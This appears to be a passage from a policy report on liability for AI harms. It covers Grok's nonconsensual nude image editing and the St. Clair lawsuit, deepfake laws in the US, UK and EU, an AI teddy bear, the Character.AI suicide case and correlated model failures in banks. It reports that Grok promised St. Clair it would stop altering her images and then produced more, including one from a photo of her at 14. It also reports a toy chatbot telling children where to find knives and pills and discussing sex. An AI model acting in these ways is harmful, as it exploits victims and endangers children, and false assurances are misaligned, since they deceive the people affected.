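The hazard came from combining a model that could produce realistic nudity, an editor that accepted photos of strangers, and a social network that supplied both the photos and an audience. In most of the cases described so far, different companies would have controlled these parts, but here one group of companies controlled all three. The group could have made the easiest fix, stopping the editor from undressing anyone in an uploaded photo, without retraining the model or persuading a supplier.

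The company also could not easily claim ignorance, because X and xAI between them had the requests, the images, the view counts and the victims' complaints. The accountability horizon that Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe hardly applies to a company that can see the whole chain.

Srikumar and colleagues expected that a single owner might make accountability simpler, but would also centralise control and limit what outsiders could see. Grok illustrates the second part of that prediction. If an independent company had built the editor, X could have banned it, and an independent model developer could have cut the editor off for breaking its terms. Because the platform, editor and model had the same owner, neither check existed. App stores may have been the strongest remaining check. NBC News reported that Apple threatened to remove the Grok app over the deepfakes.

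The owner also needs enough staff to exercise its control. Vergnolle writes that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post.

The law still treats the company's services separately. Ofcom could investigate Grok's account on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Ofcom still obtained restrictions on the app by talking to the company, but these are less secure than a legal duty. The Digital Services Act has a similar boundary problem. It requires very large platforms to assess the risks arising from their services, but none of the three annual reports X has published assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included all three variants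 of Grok because each is either part of X's service or a related system. This seems right at least for the editor built into X, but the Commission has not yet decided.

The company blames users. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). After Virginia and Oregon sued, X's safety team responded that its rules prohibit such images, that users had deliberately got around the safeguards, and that it had since tightened them. People who ask for these images deserve blame, but many of the known requests were plain sentences in public posts, and it is hard to see what safeguard those users had to get around.

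### St. Clair v. X.AI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI over explicit photos* describes her complaint. A user had asked Grok to put her and two friends in bikinis, and it did. When she objected, Grok replied that it would not use or alter her images again without her explicit consent, but it then produced many more altered images, including one made from a photo of her at 14. She reported images to X, which told her it had found no violation, and much of the material stayed up for more than a week.

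Grok's reply is an example of a fault that only the application developer could correct. A language model can write such a promise, but keeping it would have required software that recorded her refusal and checked later requests against it. X could have built that software because it ran both the chatbot and the accounts.

St. Clair's claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that the suit names only the maker of the tool and does not identify the users who wrote the requests. This at least partly avoids the problem of many hands. It may also avoid a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. Grok produced these images itself, and courts have not settled whether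 the protection covers AI output.

So far, the case has largely been a dispute over where it should be heard. xAI moved the suit to a federal court in Manhattan on the day St. Clair filed it. The same day, it sued her in Texas for breaking its terms of service, which require users to bring their claims there. On 20 October a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the company's suit, according to *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (Clough, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether Grok was defective or whether xAI is liable for the images.

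The company's argument about its terms could affect many other victims, since people whose photos are on X will often have an account. Most will also have less money and publicity than St. Clair. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a group of women suing xAI in California over similar images had to persuade a judge to let them keep their names private. The judge found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable.

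### Laws for platforms, tools and AI systems

Lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have each chosen to regulate a different part of the chain. The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

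British law applies before a deepfake is shared. Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. In its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, the government also proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. In the winter of the Grok episode, it said it would ban nudify tools as well.

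The EU's ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to revise the AI Act did not include it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to the Council and the Parliament, which each proposed a version in 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped draft the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to tackle the technology "instead of reprimanding platforms".

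The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that suppliers may not offer a system intended to make such material. They also may not offer one whose design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

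| | US Take It Down Act | UK offences | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | People who publish the images, and platforms | People who create or request the images, and suppliers of tools made for abuse | Suppliers of AI systems, and deployers who use them for this purpose |
| Point of intervention | After publication | When someone makes an image or supplies a tool | Before and during the sale of a system |
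| General-purpose image editors | No duty to build in safeguards | Probably outside the offences on tools | Must have adequate safeguards if abuse is foreseeable |
| Important gap | Images that people keep or share privately | Suppliers abroad | Suppliers abroad, and models that users modify at home |

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to a nudify app and posts the result on a social network. In the United States, posting it is a crime under the Take It Down Act, and his colleague can have it removed once she finds it. The Act doesn't cover the app, so he can make another image that evening. In England, he committed an offence when he made the first image. But the police might never discover it if he kept the image to himself, which is a reason to target the tool as well.

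The EU bans the supplier from offering the app at all. The ban may not cover the man, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so any case against him would probably fall under national criminal law. If he had used a general editor such as Grok, the most important part of the EU rule would be its second test, which asks whether the supplier could foresee the abuse and did enough about it. An offence aimed at tools built or adapted for abuse would probably not cover a product with many legitimate uses. After January 2026, no supplier of an image editor can plausibly claim that it could not foresee this abuse.

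The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) list possible safeguards at many stages, including cleaning training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. The safeguards must be in line with the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of abuse. Demonstrating this requires testing, but testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material could itself be a crime. The European Union exempts legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. Britain proposed a similar exception for authorised testers.

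The ban is harder to apply to openly released models. The second test applies only if a system can produce the material without "significant technical modification", so a developer whose safeguards hold up until someone retrains the model has a reasonable defence. Whoever publishes a version retrained for abuse can be liable as the supplier of a system intended for that purpose. The AI Act has separate rules on when a modifier takes on a model developer's duties. Under the recitals, suppliers should also correct misuse that they observe or learn about, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. A developer that has published its weights can't repair the copies people already have, so this might mean improving the next version and asking hosts to remove the worst modifications. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

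On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites in the EU were still accessible, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge the ban, but some countries had nobody to enforce it. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their regulators 15 months after the deadline, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

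The Commission supplemented the ban the same day by using the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This may be the more practical route against suppliers abroad, because a national regulator may never find the person who runs an anonymous website, while Apple and Google are easy to reach and have a great deal to lose. The Commission did not send requests to payment companies, although Civitai's ban on models of real people suggests that they can strongly influence platforms.

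## Chatbots and toys for children: is the model supplier liable?

The owner of Grok controlled the model, the application and the platform. Most companies that sell AI products for children control much less, because they pay to use a model that another company trained for a general audience. If such a product harms a child, the family may want to sue the model's supplier as well as the company that sold the product. The best-known American case on the supplier's liability was settled before a final judgment.

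### The teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore-based company, makes Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection to a language model. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought a Kumma and three other AI toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when the group's researchers talked to them.

By default, Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, though owners could choose another model on a website. With GPT-4o, the bear told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. With a model from the French developer Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, the bear usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. But in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, the GPT-4o version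 discussed explicit sexual topics in detail and introduced new ones itself.

The failure in long conversations looks inherited from the underlying model, since OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. An application developer can work around this. Miko 3, a small robot in the same tests, usually remembered nothing from one prompt to the next, so testers could not wear down its safeguards over a long conversation. Curio's stuffed rocket, Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot), refused to discuss weapons even in long conversations. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may have used a model similar to FoloToy's. If it did, FoloToy could have sold a much safer toy without changing its supplier. Both rivals had faults, though. Miko 3, for example, told testers where to find matches when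 they had set the user's age to five.

The testers were adults, and Murray and colleagues think a child would be unlikely to ask about sex in the same way. They present the answers as a sample, so readers can't work out how often the bear would fail. Their report describes no child harmed by Kumma. But the testers got the answer about knives with just one simple question, which a young child might well ask.

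### What a usage policy can achieve

OpenAI responded to PIRG's questions about toys by pointing to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. It said it also monitors activity on its services and gives developers some tools to detect harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether developers had to use those tools. OpenAI also confirmed that children under 13 may not use any of its models, which is hard to reconcile with letting toymakers build on them.

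OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR (2025) that FoloToy had violated the company's policies. FoloToy took its AI toys off sale and promised an internal safety audit, as Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reported.

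Kumma went back on sale after a week-long audit, but reports conflict on which model it then used. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website and inferred that OpenAI had restored the company's access. Gizmodo found FoloToy still advertising GPT-4o. Particle's *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* collected conflicting accounts, one of which pointed to Coze, a service owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. According to Futurism, OpenAI later said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Parents who bought the bear that winter had no reliable way to find out which company supplied its model.

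Suspension still has advantages over a lawsuit. OpenAI acted within a day and didn't have to prove that anyone had been hurt. Because the model runs on remote servers, a supplier can also affect bears that children already have, whereas toys with lead paint have to be recalled. The episode seems to have improved the product. According to Ars Technica, PIRG found that after the bear returned to the market, it no longer gave the answers about matches and sexual practices. But a toymaker that loses one supplier can turn to another, and FoloToy already offered its customers a choice of models.

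OpenAI could have noticed the problem before PIRG did, because the bear's conversations passed through OpenAI's servers, probably with standing instructions that described a toy. But a supplier with many customers needs to know which ones to watch, and OpenAI seems not to have known. When reporters asked about another toymaker, Alilo, OpenAI said it was investigating whether that company was using its service.

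PIRG later tested how suppliers screen new developers. According to Futurism, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. The same investigation found more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as running on leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Most developers would probably answer questions about intended use and age group truthfully, which would give the supplier a list of products to examine more closely, although a dishonest developer could lie.

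PIRG needed only $99 and a few hours to find the fault. FoloToy and OpenAI could each have run the same test, but neither had a strong reason to. American rules limit lead in toys to 100 parts per million, but in 2025 they had no comparable standard for what a toy says.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or characters that users invent. He became deeply attached to a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its two founders and Google.

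In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises the plaintiff's account, which it had to treat as true at that stage. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into what such a model writes. The two men left to found Character Technologies, allegedly with a model that Google had invented and first built. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

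Garcia claimed that the app was defective and that the defendants had been negligent, had failed to warn of its dangers, and had misled users into thinking its characters were real people. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the rest of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

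The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would have put it outside product liability law. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for her complaints about the ideas that the characters expressed. The design complaints included the lack of any age check, the lack of a way to report problems, and human mannerisms such as stuttering and a row of dots that imitated typing. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected everything the chatbots wrote. Conway was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, so the defendants could still raise that defence later.

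### Google as a component supplier

Conway applied the ordinary rule for component suppliers, so Garcia had to allege either that the component was defective or that Google substantially participated in integrating it into the app. Conway rejected the theory that Google supplied a component if Character Technologies merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and Conway found this sufficient at this stage.

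The court relied heavily on Google's cloud services to show that Google took part in the integration. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case in which a car-seat maker had designed its seats with the carmaker but had not participated substantially in the finished car. The comparison seems strained, because jointly designing a part is closer to integration than renting out computers is.

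The court had a better answer on a separate claim, that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. In a 2023 Supreme Court case, Twitter had avoided liability for helping terrorists partly because it gave them the same service as everyone else. Judge Conway found that Google offered its services only to highly sophisticated customers and had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. The claim also required Google to have actually known about the wrongdoing, and she accepted that its internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support that inference.

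A trial would have had to establish where the defect was. The court located it in the human-like nature of the language model, but the imitation typing dots came from the app. Eric Goldman, who is generally critical of the ruling, observes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that generative models currently have an inherent tendency to tell people what they want to hear. That would make the model part of the cause, but it could also help a supplier's defence, because it is harder to argue that a safer model was available if every competing model has the same fault.

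Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so that denial was never tested at trial. The ruling decided only what Garcia could try to prove, and other courts don't have to follow it.

### Applying the ruling to the bear

Suppose a child asks Kumma where to find matches, finds them, and burns himself. His parents would first have to show which model the bear was using that day. Even press accounts differ on which model gave the advice on finding knives, pills and matches. Landymore attributes it to Mistral's model, while Murray and colleagues obtained it with GPT-4o. FoloToy may have the records, but it would have little reason to volunteer them.

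If the model was GPT-4o, OpenAI could reply that telling someone where people usually keep matches is not a defect. Most people who ask are adults, and the answer became dangerous only when FoloToy put the model in a teddy bear. OpenAI also played a much smaller part than Google allegedly did in Character.AI. As far as anyone has reported, it sold FoloToy access on its usual terms and didn't help design the bear.

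A claim of aiding and abetting would be weaker still, because it requires actual knowledge, and being careless or even reckless in not knowing isn't enough. This gives suppliers a bad incentive not to ask whether a product is for children, since a plaintiff could later use what they learned against them. A supplier that asks for only an email address and a card number avoids that risk. The guidance by Barrett and colleagues addresses this by giving duties to any organisation that had the opportunity to find out.

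A negligence claim looks more promising for the parents. Conway held that a defendant has a duty when its conduct creates a foreseeable risk that it can control. OpenAI's rules on minors suggest it foresaw this kind of use, and the suspension shows OpenAI could stop it. OpenAI would answer that such a broad duty could make it responsible for every careless customer. A court could reasonably limit the duty to asking developers whether their products are for children and checking those that are.

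OpenAI could also argue in court that FoloToy had broken its usage policy. The company has used a similar defence before. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August, and it responded that his misuse of the product had contributed to his death. That argument would be much weaker if the user were a small child who was talking to a toy and had never agreed to any terms.

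The Raine case and the states' lawsuits over harm to children and other ChatGPT users concern a chatbot that OpenAI built on its own model, so OpenAI can't blame an application developer. It also holds the records of the conversations. A state could therefore win without establishing anything about OpenAI's liability as a component supplier for Kumma. But if a court found that the weakening of safeguards in long conversations was a defect in the model itself, families suing over other products could use that finding.

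### Four ways to divide the cost

American lawmakers and companies have proposed several ways to divide liability for such harms. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

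Senator Cynthia Lummis had introduced the RISE Act three months earlier. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published specified information about their models, and would leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for how they used those models. The bill would suit an AI medical scribe better than a toy. If the developer had disclosed the scribe's limitations and a doctor approved a note containing an invented drug, the doctor would probably be responsible for the note.

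Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts thinks that defence was already legally questionable, so AB 316 may change few outcomes. A Texas law that took effect the same day focuses on intentional misconduct, so it probably wouldn't apply to a toymaker that was merely careless.

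BSA, the software industry's trade association, argues that developers should document how their systems work and what their limitations are, while deployers should assess the risks of their own uses.

| Proposal | Status | Who would bear the cost | Effect on a claim over the bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 | Developers, and deployers who modify or misuse a system | Parents could sue OpenAI but would have to prove a defect; FoloToy might be liable for misuse |
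| RISE Act | Senate bill, introduced June 2025 | Professionals, if the developer made the required disclosures | Probably none, because no professional was involved |
| AB 316 | In force in California since January 2026 | Whoever existing law makes liable | Neither company could blame the model's autonomy, but each could still blame the other |
| Role-based duties | Industry proposal | Each company, for failing in its own role | Mostly FoloToy, which chose to put the model in a toy |

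The role-based scheme fits the case of the bear quite well. FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear, and at least two competitors had built stronger safeguards. But the scheme relies on companies acting on the information they receive. FoloToy sold the bear even though OpenAI had published its rules on minors and its warning about long conversations.

Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* argues for placing liability mainly on developers, where it claims the cost to society is lowest. This looks wrong for FoloToy's bear, which the company could have tested cheaply, but more plausible for the market as a whole. China alone has more than 1,500 AI toy companies, by Murray and colleagues' count, and an American family would struggle to sue most of them. There are few leading model suppliers, and several are wealthy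 American companies.

Making the case depend on whether the model is defective might still be a mistake. An essay published by Lawfare objects that product liability focuses on unsafe features and pays too little attention to what the people behind a system did. In the bear's case, OpenAI's conduct is easier to criticise than its model. A court could examine what the company's staff did to find out who was building toys, without deciding whether a general-purpose model should ever give the location of matches.

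Federal policy could weaken the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them. Under the order, the draft should not override child-safety laws. AB 316 would help an injured child's family, but it might not fall under that exception because it is a general liability rule.

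### Tracing the choices behind a harm

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way of applying existing legal principles to any such case. His 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers, as The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* explains:

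- the objective that the developer sets for the system;
- its training and alignment, including the choice of data;
- its deployment, including the audience, permissions and safeguards;
- the user's instructions;
- care after release, including monitoring and responding to failures.

At each layer, a court would ask whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. In the bear's case, OpenAI chose the objective and training, and FoloToy chose the deployment. The child asked the questions but could hardly be at fault for doing so. Both companies shared the task of care after release, and both acted only after PIRG published its findings.

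Hilbert accepts that existing institutions would struggle to apply this scheme. When several companies contribute to one injury, the victim may be unable to separate each company's share. He compares this with the American Superfund law on hazardous waste, which can make one polluter pay for an entire clean-up if the harm can't be divided. A similar rule would let the parents recover everything from OpenAI if FoloToy couldn't pay, but it would also sometimes make a supplier pay for a toymaker's mistakes.

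Victims also lack access to evidence inside the companies. Hilbert would let courts presume that a company had been careless when foreseeable harm occurred, unless it could show adequate care. This would reduce a supplier's incentive to avoid asking about its customers, because a supplier that knew nothing about them would struggle to show that it had been careful. His other two concerns are that systems change after release and that courts are slow. Kumma went back on sale after a one-week audit, possibly with a different model, and Garcia's case took over a year to reach a settlement.

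The main objection to relying on liability is that it comes after the harm and requires proof of what caused it. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful in advance, but probably has less effect on a small foreign toymaker than on OpenAI. Causation can be very hard to prove when the harm is psychological. According to Garcia's complaint, her son saw a therapist who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, because the therapist didn't know about Character.AI. Harm from some of the toys could be even harder to trace. When a tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if he left, it replied that it would be "very sad", and no study has yet followed children who grew up with such a companion.

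Regulators can act on lead in toys without this kind of proof. In the first half of 2025, the Consumer Product Safety Commission cited 65 shipments of toys for having too much lead, and it didn't have to show that a child had been poisoned. A standard for toys' conversations could work the same way and would apply whichever model the toy used. Conversation is harder to test than lead because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. But a tester could ask a fixed set of questions many times, continue some conversations for an hour, and repeat the test whenever the toymaker changed the model.

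The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from October 2025, would go further and ban chatbot companions for minors. That would avoid having to decide what a toy may say. If the ban applied broadly, it might also deprive children of some useful products, since at least one study found that talking to a chatbot helped primary-school pupils learn English.

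## Banks that depend on the same few AI models

When many banks use the same AI model, a single outage, faulty update or security flaw at the model's developer can affect all of them at once. This matters because one bank's failure does much less damage if the others are still working. Regulators can't detect this danger by testing the model or checking one bank's system, because it depends on how many banks use the model and for what.

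### The arithmetic of shared dependence

If each of ten banks has a 1% chance of an AI failure on any given day, the expected number of failures is 0.1 a day, or one every ten days, whatever causes them.

If ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day and the causes are independent, the chance that all ten fail that day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, too small to expect it even once in the lifetime of the universe. If every failure comes from a shared model, the chance that all ten fail that day is 1%, so it would happen three or four times a year on average.

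Sharing a model also reduces the number of days on which any bank fails. At least one bank fails on almost 10% of days if the causes are independent, but on 1% if they are shared. Each bank's own record looks the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks separately couldn't tell whether the causes were shared.

Even a little reliance on a shared model makes banks much more likely to fail together. If only a tenth of each bank's risk comes from the shared model and the rest from its own systems, all ten still fail together on about one day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years. Adding more banks that use the same model doesn't lower that rate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a general version of this result for AI agents built on one foundation model, in which the average loss on the worst days stays above a fixed minimum however many agents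 there are.

If one bank's fraud checks stop working, its customers can pay from an account at another bank, unless every bank has the same problem. Failures can also happen without an outage. Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* that developers often change their models in unexpected or undocumented ways, which can make products built on them malfunction. Even a model that is running normally may give every bank the same wrong answer.

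### When everyone chooses the most accurate algorithm

Banks may choose the same model because it is the best. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces and never breaks down.

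The paper's main example is hiring, but its argument is also meant to apply to lending. Two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to choose from the ranking the first has already used, including any mistakes in it. A human evaluator would have given the second firm an independent judgment.

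The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate in either ranking must on average be better than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor is less accurate, because a less accurate competitor leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if both kept their human evaluators. Each firm considers its own gain from the algorithm and ignores the harm to its competitor.

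The effect can be quite small. In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and ranking errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model that fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's framework. If each human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, the two firms' hires are worth 4.48 points in total on average. If both firms switch to an algorithm that ranks the best candidate first 60% of the time, the total falls to 4.47, but neither firm would gain by switching back. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 64% of the time, the total rises to 4.54. In this example, the paradox arises only when the algorithm is slightly better than the people it replaces.

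Monoculture may also harm particular people. A borrower whom one bank wrongly rejects can usually try another, but that won't help if every bank's model makes the same mistake. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people who get a bad outcome from every decision-maker by the share expected if the decisions were unrelated. For example, if three banks each reject 20% of applicants and their decisions are unrelated, 0.8% of applicants will be rejected by all three. If the actual share is 4%, the score is five.

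Bommasani and colleagues tested the measure on three fairness datasets, counting a wrong classification as a bad outcome. When models shared training data, they misclassified the same individuals more often. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of the model led to more shared errors than fine-tuning did. An application developer may therefore be able to reduce the problem without changing supplier, although the models in these tests were much less capable than the ones banks can now buy.

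### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from a less popular developer can help a bank avoid shared mistakes only if different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

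The models agreed far more often than they would by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also tended to make the same errors as each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Three papers found similar patterns in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better, and *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) examined models that label documents for social scientists. The figures below use different measures, so each can be compared only with the baseline beside it.

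| Study | What it measured | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | How often two models that are both wrong give the same answer | 60% and 42% on the two leaderboards | 33% and 13% if they guessed at random |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Correlation of errors on 568 forecasts | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Correlation of errors between leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one |
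| *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* | Overlap between the documents that two models mislabel | 0.52 in one dataset | 0.13 if errors were independent |

Some of these baselines exaggerate the problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two models could easily choose the same one without sharing a fault. Forecasters also tend to err in the same direction when something surprising happens, and the figure for human forecasters comes from an earlier study. The document-labelling results are harder to explain without a shared fault. If the documents were simply difficult, every kind of model should mislabel the same ones, but RoBERTa, an older and smaller type of language model, made different mistakes.

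*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because it shows that an apparent shared weakness can come from the format of a test. Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as would happen if the models lacked the same knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who measured whether models choose the same wrong answer to a single question.

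None of these studies examined banks' own decisions. The closest evidence comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which put AI agents into simulated financial markets. Highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than weaker models from the same company.

This is a problem for measures of the danger that count shared suppliers. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), for example, uses a formula in which AI makes two banks' decisions more alike only to the extent that they buy from the same suppliers. Two banks with different suppliers would score zero, even if their models made many of the same mistakes. A second supplier protects a bank well against an outage but less well against a shared error. To catch shared errors, a bank might do better to check its main model's answers with a quite different kind of model, although the second model will often be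 less accurate.

### How concentrated British finance has become

The best recent evidence on AI use is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI.

Outside suppliers provided the AI in 53% of the systems that UK financial firms rated as highly important, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). The three largest suppliers of model access accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud companies for 79%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). CMS's *BoE/FCA* puts the 2024 survey figures at 44% and 73%.

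The increase may be slightly smaller than it looks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the set of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that most of the detailed findings come from only 105 firms. The share of relationships also doesn't measure how much a bank depends on each one. A bank that uses a model to screen payments is far more exposed than one that uses it to summarise meetings.

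Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. This is another case of Cobbe, Veale and Singh's accountability horizon. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) notes that even a bank that knew its own supplier thoroughly would not know how many competitors depended on the same model, and that no single firm can remove the shared dependency through its own controls.

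For now, people make most of the important decisions. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action that a person then approves. That approval should prevent some shared errors from becoming shared losses, unless staff approve recommendations without much thought. It doesn't protect a bank from an outage if the bank no longer has enough staff to do the work by hand. The AI Security Institute counts both problems, acting on wrong outputs and being unprepared when a system suddenly becomes unavailable, as systemic overreliance.

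According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as a way AI could threaten the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The Board will publish a final work programme early that year.

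### How a bank regulator can reach a bank's supplier

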